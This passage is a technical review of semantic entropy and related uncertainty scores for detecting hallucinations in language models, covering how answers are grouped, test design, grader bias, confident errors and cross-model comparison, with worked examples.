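Even 80% agreement on pairs of answers can leave an error in the entropy estimate. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the software wrongly puts one in its own cluster, it misjudges 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 nats. Such errors push the estimate up, so they can partly hide the downward bias of a small sample.

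The small entailment model is the best choice on these figures, since it also takes little compute. Embeddings are less suitable for short factual answers, because "G12C" and "G12D" appear in almost identical sentences, but they can cover many languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used multilingual embeddings to group answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Native speakers helped them choose the similarity limit.

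Kuhn and colleagues include the question with each answer when they test for entailment. Without it, "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", because a single word makes no claim. McCabe and colleagues left the question out and still got good results from the small entailment model, but they don't report that model's accuracy with the question included. When detecting errors, they asked for complete sentences, which depend less on context. Including the question is safer when answers are short. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking some real groupings by hand before relying on the method.

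### Degrees of similarity

Whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer depends on why somebody is asking. A historian may need only the year, while a lawyer checking a contract may need the day. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* therefore starts from a task-specific measure of how similar a reply is to a hypothetical true one, instead of from fixed groups of replies.

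One way to compute an entropy from degrees of similarity is to put them in a table with a row and a column for each answer. Dividing every entry by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1, so the entropy formula can be applied to them. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 when s is 1 and 0.69 nats when s is 0. A similarity of 0.8 between the year and the full date gives 0.33 nats, so the software can treat them as partly similar instead of as either identical or unrelated.

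A more elaborate method of this type was among the top three in McCabe and colleagues' comparison. Another, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, ranked sixth. It scores n answers as

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

where f(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, and τ is a scale setting. McCabe and colleagues measured similarity by shared word sequences and set τ to 1. With ten answers, the score then runs from −3.30 if all are identical to −2.46 if they have no words in common. It can rank questions but isn't an estimate of entropy in nats. Word overlap also handles the Sotorasib case badly, since "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" share three of their four words.

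Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, combine embeddings with entailment scores, so that two answers count as similar only if both measures agree. Each answer can belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order. They then use Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

H_α = ln(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

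A higher α gives more weight to common meanings. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.10 nats at α = 0, 0.90 as α approaches 1, and 0.78 at α = 2. The value at α = 0 is ln 3 because it depends only on the number of meanings. Their method uses eigenvalues as the pᵢ instead of shares.

Li and Du report that their method gives more stable estimates than earlier methods when samples are small or the similarity scores are unreliable. But it has at least four settings (the balance between embeddings and entailment, the number of groups, the sharpness of membership, and α), and two studies that choose any of them differently can get different numbers from the same answers.

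### Estimating the entropy from one answer

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. Most of that computing usually goes into generating the extra answers, because a small entailment model can compare them quickly. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detection methods in *OpenHalDet* and likewise found that collecting the evidence often took more computing than scoring it.

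In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They get the training labels by calculating semantic entropy from repeated answers to a set of questions. For a new question, the probe needs only one pass through the model instead of repeated sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses these probes to check answers based on retrieved documents, puts the loss of precision at about 10%.

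Training such a probe requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own answers. But it requires access to hidden states, which companies seldom provide for commercial models, and each model needs its own probe. Even a perfect probe would miss confident errors, because the entropy measure it is trained to predict also misses them.

Researchers can instead train a detector on graded answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) does this with hidden states and labels from a judge model. Such a detector could in principle learn to recognise confident errors, but it may not work on unfamiliar questions. In the 2024 experiment, the classifier trained on graded answers was less accurate when the test questions came from a different dataset. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer probes for long texts as a step towards practical use because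 they need less computation than repeated sampling.

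## Testing whether entropy predicts errors

In the 2024 experiment, semantic entropy detected wrong answers to mostly factual questions with an AUROC of 0.79. Later studies of other models and tasks mostly found lower figures, some barely above chance. The difference comes partly from how researchers run the test and partly from the kind of error their questions produce.

### Designing the check

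The test uses questions with known answers, preferably the kind that users will ask. A grader labels each answer right or wrong, and the researchers compute the AUROC for entropy as a predictor of wrong answers. Abstentions are neither right nor wrong, so the test needs a rule for them. Li and colleagues exclude them in OpenHalDet, a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets.

AUROC measures how well the score ranks answers. Someone running a chatbot will also want to know how much accuracy improves when it withholds the most doubtful answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the chatbot withholds the 20 answers with the highest entropy. If 15 of those 20 are wrong, 65 of the remaining 80 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 81%. Withholding 20 at random would leave accuracy at about 70%, and withholding 20 wrong answers would raise it to 87.5%. Researchers often repeat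 this for every possible share of withheld answers and report the average accuracy. That average depends heavily on the model's original accuracy, so it is suitable for comparing detectors on the same model but not for comparing a detector's performance across models.

The number of errors limits the precision of the test. With 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, an AUROC of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.87. Many differences between published detectors are smaller than the width of that interval.

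A working filter needs a threshold, although AUROC doesn't. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose the threshold that minimized the combined number of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they kept the natural mix, in which errors were much rarer, the best threshold was more lenient and let more confident errors through. A filter whose threshold was chosen on a set full of hard questions may therefore withhold too many answers to easy ones. The threshold should also be chosen on different questions from those used to report the result.

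Detectors that learn from graded answers also need to be tested on questions they haven't seen, because a detector trained on some answers to a question has an advantage on the others. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Confidence Manifold* by keeping all the answers to a question together in either the training or the test data.

### Wrong labels and long answers

Grading mistakes affect the AUROC in different ways, depending on whether they are related to the score. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share b of those labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the measured value is

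AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

where A is the value with perfect labels. If A is 0.80 and both shares are 10%, the test gives 0.74. Random grading mistakes therefore make a detector look worse than it is.

Grading mistakes that correlate with entropy can make it look much better at predicting errors. One simple grading method counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.29. A grader that requires at least 0.3 would mark this correct reply as wrong but accept "It's Paris", which scores 0.67. If the reference were "The capital of France is Paris", the grader would also accept "The capital of France is Lyon", because five of the six words match.

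Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are right. An uncertainty score that depends only on length, and is higher for long answers, can't predict these errors, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks every long answer wrong but grades the short ones correctly. Then 50 short answers are labelled right, and 50 short and 100 long answers are labelled wrong. The long answers all score higher than the answers labelled right, and the short answers labelled wrong tie with them, so the measured AUROC is (100 + 50 × ½)/150, or about 0.83.

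Longer replies tend to have a higher sum of token entropies and a lower mean, so a grader that penalises long answers will make the sum seem better at predicting errors and the mean seem worse. A 2025 paper by Santilli and colleagues is about this problem, and its subtitle includes the phrase "spurious interactions with response length". Cho and colleagues cite it for finding that the choice of grader can substantially change how well a detector seems to perform.

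A judge model that compares meanings avoids the mistake about Paris, but it may have its own length bias. A simple safeguard is to report the AUROC of length alone next to the detector's. Cho and colleagues did this for a classifier that uses a model's hidden states. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of right and wrong answers lowered the classifier's performance by only 1.3%, so length explains little of its success.

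### Entropy against other detectors

OpenHalDet runs every detector on the same replies. For methods that need repeated answers, Li and colleagues sampled five per question at a temperature of 1. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade the main reply against reference answers. The table gives AUROCs for six of the detectors, averaged here over the four models in the main results (two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, 3 to 14 billion parameters).

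| Detector | What it uses | Question answering | Maths | Summaries | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Sampled answers, not grouped | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one reply | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own reply | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
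| SelfCheckGPT | Whether sampled answers support the reply | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states and graded examples | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in all four columns, even though perplexity (a rescaled average surprisal) needs only one reply. In the 2024 experiment, semantic entropy had beaten the simpler measures it was compared with. Different tasks probably explain part of the reversal. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, while OpenHalDet includes reading comprehension and other tasks where the model is given the relevant text.

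Semantic entropy's poor result on maths seems to have another cause. Length-normalised entropy reached 0.74 on the same sampled answers, so the samples did contain information about errors that semantic entropy did not capture. The models wrote out their working, and two correct derivations may not entail each other even if they end with the same number. Grouping only the final answers might have worked better.

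Another result suggests that five samples are too few to estimate entropy reliably, or that something else went wrong with the measurement. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states had an AUROC of 0.81, while semantic entropy itself had 0.63. A probe that reproduced semantic entropy exactly would also have had 0.63. The probe may have averaged out the noise in its training labels or picked up other signs of error.

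The figures near 0.5 need some caution too. The main results contain more than 500 AUROCs and none is below 0.5, although several detectors barely work on some tasks. If the direction of each score had been fixed in advance, a few would almost certainly have fallen below 0.5 by chance. Scores pointing the wrong way were probably reversed. If so, the 0.53 for summaries might include models for which higher entropy went with better answers.

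SAPLMA, the strongest detector in the table for question answering, was trained on graded answers from the same dataset as its test questions. This gave it an advantage over semantic entropy, which used no graded answers. Users may not have such answers for the kind of questions they want to check.

### A reversed score

Cherif did reverse scores in HalluScan, and disclosed it. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 150 questions: 50 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 50 from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 50 from ARC-Challenge (school science). Over all 600 replies, asking the model to rate its own claims had an AUROC of 0.688, and agreement between five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.638. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.527, but only after Cherif reversed the score because right answers had varied slightly more than wrong ones, so the original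 AUROC was 0.473.

Cherif's explanation is that small models settle on common misconceptions when they are wrong, and phrase correct answers in more varied ways. The results for individual datasets don't fit this well. On ARC-Challenge, reversing the score raised the AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70, but only five of the 200 replies were wrong. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original had 0.55, meaning that higher entropy weakly predicted errors.

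Pooling the three datasets creates a larger problem, because the pooled figures partly measure whether a score is higher on harder datasets. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of the Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge. A detector that ranked questions only by dataset, in that order, would have an AUROC of about 0.91. That is far above the AUROC of the best real detector, even though this one could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any dataset.

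The top two methods switch places when the scores are averaged over separate combinations of model and dataset, with agreement between answers at 0.686 and self-rating at 0.627. These averages are also shaky because there are so few ARC-Challenge errors. Semantic entropy doesn't look useful for these small models under either calculation. But agreement between answers relies on the same idea and did fairly well, so the weakness of semantic entropy may lie in how it groups answers.

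### Languages other than English

OpenHalDet's multilingual test, Belebele, consists of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.65 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.52 and 0.56 with the two Qwen models. The average was 0.62, the same as for question answering in general.

Self-evaluation did much worse. It was one of the best methods for question answering, at 0.73, but it averaged 0.55 on Belebele and was close to chance with three of the four models. A model's assessment of its own answer may be less reliable in languages it handles poorly, but the comparison can't establish this because the two columns differ in task as well as language.

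The test also leaves out one of the main difficulties, which is grouping answers by meaning in different languages. The model only has to choose a letter, so software can group its answers by letter alone. Free-text answers would need a grouping method that works in the language concerned, such as the multilingual embeddings that Datta and colleagues used. The single figure for each model combines many languages, so a complete failure in some of them might not show.

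### Confident errors about known facts

A low-entropy error might simply mean that a model has learned something false. Simhi and colleagues looked for a stranger case, in which the model gives a confident wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly:

1. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly again and again, with and without random sampling.
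2. They asked the same questions after a harmless introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
4. They measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy.

The best threshold classified between 10% and 40% of these errors as certain. This pattern held for all three measures and for models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model made its errors with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter one.

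These percentages alone could reflect noise, because any imperfect detector will put some errors on the wrong side of a threshold. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors in both settings. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of questions with confident errors in both settings by the number with confident errors in either. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% with certainty measured by the first token, compared with 4% for random groups of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy it was 17%, compared with 3%. The gap was smaller on Natural Questions, where the overlap was 7%, compared with 3%.

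Some confident errors are therefore specific to a model and question, not accidents of measurement, although most confident errors did not recur in the other setting. The story about Alice and Bob is also not entirely neutral. It says that Alice is the smarter student and that Bob, who will answer, only needs to pass, so a model that continues it with a wrong answer may be portraying Bob accurately. The child's request contains no such hint, so it provides better evidence.

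These errors would disappear if the introduction changed, which suggests varying the prompt as well as the random seed when sampling. Suppose a model names the right city five times when asked directly, and the same wrong city five times when a child asks. The entropy is zero for each prompt, but ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over all ten answers. The combined entropy would flag the question, although it would not show which answer was right.

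In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors into four types, by whether the model knew the correct answer and whether it was certain of the answer it gave. They checked their test of knowledge with steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's hidden states to influence its replies. Steering towards correct answers should help only when the model knows the answer. It removed up to 22% of errors about facts the model had seemed to know, and less than 8% of errors about facts it hadn't. The gap supports their classification, though most errors of both kinds remained.

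They report that models make high-certainty errors despite knowing the answer at a rate of 9% to 43%, presumably as a share of the errors about known facts. Some methods for reducing hallucinations did well on average but failed unusually often on this group. A classifier trained to find such errors beat the general methods by 1% to 5%, a small gain for a detector that requires graded examples and access to hidden states.

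### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions, which a model may well repeat on every attempt.

Cho and colleagues tested whether entropy predicts errors by sampling five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The wrong answers varied more, but if these figures are in nats, they correspond to only 1.06 and 1.12 equally likely meanings. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by semantic entropy was 0.58.

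Five answers give only a coarse measure of entropy. If entropy is calculated by counting, the smallest possible value above zero is 0.50 nats, which occurs when four answers agree and one differs. An average of 0.115 would then mean that at least 77% of the wrong answers had zero entropy. (The standard deviations in the paper are too small for a single count of five answers, so Cho and colleagues may have averaged several counts or weighted the answers by probability.) Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1 also made the answers less varied, so the method may work slightly better than the test suggests.

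The result was similar for the four models in their main comparison. These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Cherif's figure of 0.55 for TruthfulQA, before the score was reversed, is in the same range.

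The last column does not by itself show that the models contain more accurate information than their answers reflect, because the classifier had several advantages. It learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, and both its training and its test used answers supplied by the dataset, not text that the model had written. Cho and colleagues leave detection in a model's own replies to future work. A classifier trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on three other datasets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models trained to follow instructions.

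Another experiment supports the idea that misconceptions are a special case. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether given answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, covering science questions, common sense and fact-checking, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Their main comparison gives 0.64 on TruthfulQA for the same model and method, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are much lower than on the other datasets. Cho and colleagues also claim in their abstract that semantic entropy performs as well as the classifier on standard questions. Their experiment on those questions tested only the model's verdicts on the answers, so the claim about entropy goes beyond the evidence.

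Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict entropy instead of correctness. As one would expect, these classifiers failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA.

### Errors that follow other errors

In a long reply, an early falsehood can lead to others. A model that names the wrong employer for a scientist may then invent a job title and a project there. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied such chains in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long replies on 401 topics, and Claude used web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported.

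Errors came in runs. In replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one. For the smallest model, the rates were 80% and 74%. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but each error raised the risk of another by more than it did in the smallest model.

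Token entropy could be used to detect the beginning of a run, but it fell quickly afterward. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim, rose to 1.39 at the claim's first token, and settled at 0.63. The extra entropy halved in less than one token. The gap between the model's probabilities and those of a larger model lasted longer, with a half-life of about three tokens.

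Chakrabarti then measured semantic entropy for each unsupported claim. The software compared the claim with 25 other replies to the same prompt and sorted the replies by whether they supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The entropy over these three groups can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

| Model | First unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that followed directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
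| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The later errors had 28% to 34% less entropy, and there were almost four times as many of them (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti describes semantic entropy as "blind" to these errors, but the figures show that it still gives a signal, though a weaker one.

They also don't show how much harder the later errors are to detect, because that depends on the entropy of supported claims at the same point in a reply. If supported claims late in a reply also have lower entropy, entropy could distinguish them from errors as well as it does at the start. Chakrabarti doesn't compare the detectors directly or say which works best.

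The way the software grouped the replies could explain part of the drop. Suppose a model invents an award that none of its other 25 replies mentions. All 25 then count as neutral, and the entropy is zero, the same as if all 25 had confirmed the award. Later claims are often more specific, so other replies may be less likely to mention them. Farquhar and colleagues' method for long texts avoids this problem by asking the model questions about each claim. Counting the replies that support a claim would also flag the invented award.

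Chakrabarti gives a mathematical reason for the blindness as well. For each possible next token x, let

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

where p is the model's probability and q is that of a stronger reference model. The average of δ² over the model's own choices splits into the square of the average gap and the variance of the gap, which Chakrabarti calls risk. Since the variance depends on q, no detector that sees only p can calculate it.

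This is correct, but a score can be useful without determining whether an answer is true, which no detector can do from p alone. It only has to rise and fall with the errors, and Chakrabarti's own measurements show entropy and risk rising together at the first unsupported claim. Experiments are needed to test whether they diverge later. The evidence that they do is stronger for token entropy, which Chakrabarti tracked token by token as it faded, than for semantic entropy.

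### Questions with several right answers

Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. "When did London host the Summer Olympics?" has three correct answers: 1908, 1948 and 2012. A model that gives each of them a third of the time has a semantic entropy of 1.10 nats, the same as a model that picks evenly among three invented birthdays. An entropy filter that withholds the invented birthdays would also withhold the correct Olympic years.

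Such questions can distort a test's result in either direction. If the answer key accepts all three years, the model's answers are right but have high entropy, which lowers the AUROC. If the key lists only 2012, two-thirds of the answers are wrongly counted as errors, and their high entropy raises the AUROC. The long answers about Paris also combined faulty labels with a high score. OpenHalDet keeps several acceptable answers where a dataset provides them. HACK counts any answer that differs from the dataset's as a hallucination, so some of its uncertain errors may be right answers to unclear questions.

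When researchers can list the possible meanings of a question, they can separate the two sources of entropy:

H(answer) = I(answer; meaning) + H(answer given the meaning)

The first term on the right is the mutual information, which here measures how much of the variety comes from the different meanings. The second is the variety that remains once the meaning is clear. If the question becomes "When did London host the Summer Olympics for the third time?" and the model always says 2012, the second term is zero. For the invented birthdays, a more precise question leaves the entropy at 1.10 nats.

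This takes more samples because the model has to answer every version of the question several times. Somebody also has to notice that the question is unclear. Chakrabarti cites a 2024 method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues that prompts a model repeatedly to separate its lack of knowledge from legitimate variety in the answers. A chatbot could also ask the user which Games they meant, which would be more helpful than withholding the answer or choosing a year at random.

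### The mix of errors

AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers. If a test contains two kinds of error, its AUROC is therefore the weighted average of the values for each kind:

AUROC = w × A₁ + (1 − w) × A₂

Here w is the share of errors that are arbitrary, and A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs for arbitrary and confident errors against the same right answers.

Suppose entropy separates arbitrary errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.90 but can't separate confident errors from right answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. If 80% of the errors on a test are arbitrary and the rest are confident, the overall AUROC is 0.82. If only 20% are arbitrary, it is 0.58. The detector performs the same on each kind of error in both tests, and the overall AUROC differs only because the questions produce a different mix of errors.

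The real studies follow this pattern fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 with questions that exposed missing knowledge, while Cho and colleagues got 0.58 with questions about popular misconceptions. A model that has never learned a birthday has to choose from hundreds of dates and will probably choose differently next time. With a popular myth, one wrong answer is much more likely than the others. The two studies also used different models, numbers of samples and temperatures, so the kind of question may not explain the whole gap.

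Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for arbitrary errors, so they would predict the low AUROC on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions.

The reply is fair, but a user who sees low entropy still can't tell whether the model knows the answer or has learned the wrong one. Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors almost by definition, since those are the errors that change between attempts. Experiments are needed to find out how many of a model's errors are arbitrary on the questions that people actually ask it.

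By the same reasoning, asking for the date of an invented battle should produce varied answers and high entropy. Entropy may be lower when a question asks for the meaning of an invented term whose parts suggest one obvious definition. A model will probably explain "levamisole dermatitis" the same way every time, and will probably do the same with bixonimania once it has found the planted articles. When a user insists on a particular wrong answer, the model may repeat it on every attempt, and entropy measured after the objection would be low.

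Researchers who induce errors in several of these ways should therefore calculate a separate AUROC for each, and report the share of wrong answers that had zero entropy. No entropy threshold can separate these wrong answers from right answers that also have zero entropy. Sampling more answers at the same settings will help only if the model sometimes produces a different answer.

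## Comparing models on robustness

A model's mean token entropy depends on how it splits text into tokens, how long its replies are and how its developer trained it, as well as on how sure it is of its facts. A model with a mean of 0.8 nats is therefore not necessarily less sure of its facts than one with 0.4. It is safer to use entropy to rank answers within each model, and to compare models on their errors.

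### Why raw entropies are not on one scale

Different model families usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose a model picks evenly among four surnames for an invented author, so the choice has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If each surname is a single token, the mean entropy over the surname is 1.39. If each is three tokens long and the first token determines the surname, the entropies are 1.39, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.46. If the first token only narrows the choice to two surnames and the second decides between them, the entropies are 0.69, 0.69 and 0, which halves the maximum. Of the mean, maximum and sum, only the sum is the same in all three cases.

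Reply length has a similar effect, since a long explanation dilutes the entropy of the few tokens that state the answer. Semantic entropy avoids both problems when it is calculated by counting how many sampled answers share each meaning. It still depends on the temperature and the number of samples, but researchers can usually keep these the same for every model. They have much less control over post-training and hidden reasoning.

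Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to give the kind of reply that graders prefer. In a common form, they reward good replies and penalise the model for drifting from its original probabilities. The best compromise between the two gives a reply y the probability

new(y) ∝ old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose graders slightly prefer replies that look familiar, so that the reward includes a term α ln old(y). Considering only that term,

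new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula again, with T = 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the trained model at a temperature of 1 behaves like the original model at 0.5. For four answers with original probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.08 nats, although the model has learned no new facts. Real rewards are more complicated, but two models with the same temperature setting can have different effective temperatures.

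Some published figures are consistent with such an effect. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* reports AUROCs for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on eight question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy averages 0.64 for Llama and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, while mean token entropy averages 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini's ten sampled answers to each question seldom differed, many of its wrong answers would have had zero semantic entropy. Other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

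Hidden reasoning can also make a model's answers less varied. Suppose a model would name one mutation 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. If it instead drafts five answers in its reasoning and gives the most common one, it names the first mutation 94% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.22 nats, although the model has gained no new information. If the first mutation is wrong and the second is right, the model's error rate rises from 80% to 94% as its entropy falls.

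Mason and Anand report that their entropy signal carried over between model architectures, with a rank correlation of 0.762. A rank correlation compares orderings, so it can be high even if one model's entropies are all twice as large as another's.

### Equal entropy, unequal hallucination

Even if two models' entropies were on the same scale, a low average could come from good replies or bad ones. Suppose researchers ask two models 100 questions about invented things, repeating each question ten times. Model A abstains every time on 90 questions and invents ten different answers to each of the other 10. Model B also invents ten different answers to each of 10 questions, but for each of the other 90 it gives the same invented answer every time.

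For both models, 90 questions have an entropy of 0 and 10 have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the average is 0.23 nats. But model A hallucinates on 10% of the questions and model B on 100%.

Changing how the entropy treats abstentions does not solve the problem. The table gives the average entropy in nats under three rules.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat abstentions as one more meaning | 0.23 | 0.23 |
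| Leave out questions on which the model abstained | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Give abstentions the maximum entropy | 2.30 | 0.23 |

Under the last two rules, A looks ten times as uncertain as B, so ranking the models from lowest entropy to highest would put B, which invents everything, first. Farquhar and colleagues used a version of the maximum-entropy rule for claims in biographies, but it doesn't suit questions about invented things.

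Low-entropy abstentions and low-entropy inventions differ only in content, so the grader has to separate them. Researchers can sort the questions into four groups by the replies they get: stable abstentions, varied abstentions, stable inventions and varied inventions. Model A then has 90 stable abstentions and 10 varied inventions, and model B has 90 stable inventions and 10 varied ones. Questions on which a model sometimes abstains and sometimes invents need a fifth group.

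### The Calibrated Entropy Score

One attempt to put entropies on a common scale is the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), from *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint*. It replaces each raw entropy with its position among the model's usual entropies:

1. Collect replies that a grader has marked as correct, and pool the entropies of all their tokens.
2. Let F(z) be the share of those entropies that are no greater than z.
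3. For a new reply, calculate the mean token entropy h̄ and the maximum h_max.
4. Combine their positions: CES = √(F(h̄) × F(h_max)).

Suppose a reply has a mean entropy of 0.17 nats and a maximum of 1.28. If 70% of the model's reference entropies are at or below 0.17 and 96% are at or below 1.28, the score is √(0.70 × 0.96), or 0.82. For a model with generally higher entropies, the shares might be 50% and 90%. The same reply would score 0.67, because its entropies are less unusual for that model.

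The paper says that the scores are directly comparable across models and tasks without setting a new threshold. However, its experiments used a separate reference curve for each of the 80 pairings of model and dataset, built from the same 500 answers being tested. Anyone who applies the score to a new model therefore still needs replies from that model first, to calibrate a curve instead of a threshold.

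The main results also don't test the claim, because each is an AUROC calculated within one model and dataset. Converting the mean entropy to a percentile preserves the order of the replies apart from ties, so only adding the maximum can improve the AUROC. The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for mean entropy alone.

A proper test would be to choose a threshold on one model, apply it unchanged to another, and compare how often each model's correct replies are wrongly flagged. Reply length would probably cause some differences. If the token entropies were independent draws from the reference curve, F(h_max) would average n/(n + 1) for a reply of n tokens, which is 0.67 for two tokens and 0.98 for forty. A model that answers in a word or two would therefore tend to get lower scores than one that answers in sentences, even if both were correct.

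The paper proves that the false alarm rate falls quickly as replies get longer. For a threshold that corresponds to a mean entropy g nats above the average for correct replies, the rate is at most

e^(−2m(g/ln d)²)

where m is the number of tokens in the reply and d is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a generous g of 0.5, this guarantees only that a 100-token reply has a false alarm rate below 70%. Bringing the limit down to 5% takes about 830 tokens, and the replies in the experiments had at most 256. (If the software uses only the 20 most likely tokens, about 54 are enough.) The true rate may be much lower, but the guarantee is weak for replies of ordinary length.

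Another version of CES needs no grading, because it builds the curve from all of a model's replies. Its AUROC was about the same as the graded version's. But it would hide a difference between models like A and B, because a percentile removes differences in level between models, including those that come from hallucination. Model B's reference curve would consist entirely of inventions, so a typical invention would get an ordinary score. The paper proves that the curve moves by at most the share of hallucinations among the replies. That shift is small at 4%, the lowest rate in the experiments, but could be large at 78%, the highest.

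CES is therefore a reasonable way to rank one model's replies when only one reply per question is available, but a higher average CES is not evidence that one model hallucinates more than another.

### Comparing how well entropy works

Researchers can calculate the AUROC within each model to measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. This avoids the problem of scale because it never compares one model's entropy with another's. If abstentions count as right answers to questions about invented things, model A has an AUROC of 1. Model B has no right answers, so its AUROC is undefined.

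The AUROC has to be computed separately for each model, because pooling models can distort it in the same way that pooling datasets did in HalluScan.

The choice of uncertainty score can also change the order of the models. In the paper's figures, semantic entropy works better on Llama 3 8B and token entropy works slightly better on GPT-4o-mini. The paper's list of random seeds indicates that the open and commercial models answered different samples of questions, which is another reason not to rank the two groups on small gaps. A model's AUROC also depends on how many of its mistakes are confident.

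An entropy filter can also change which of two models is more accurate. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and a filter withholds each model's 40 highest-entropy answers. Both models then have 60% coverage, meaning the system shows answers to 60% of the questions.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers among the 40 withheld | 10 | 27 |
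| Right answers among the 60 shown | 50 (83%) | 57 (95%) |

C is more accurate than D without a filter but less accurate with one. An organisation that can send 40% of its questions to a person should choose D.

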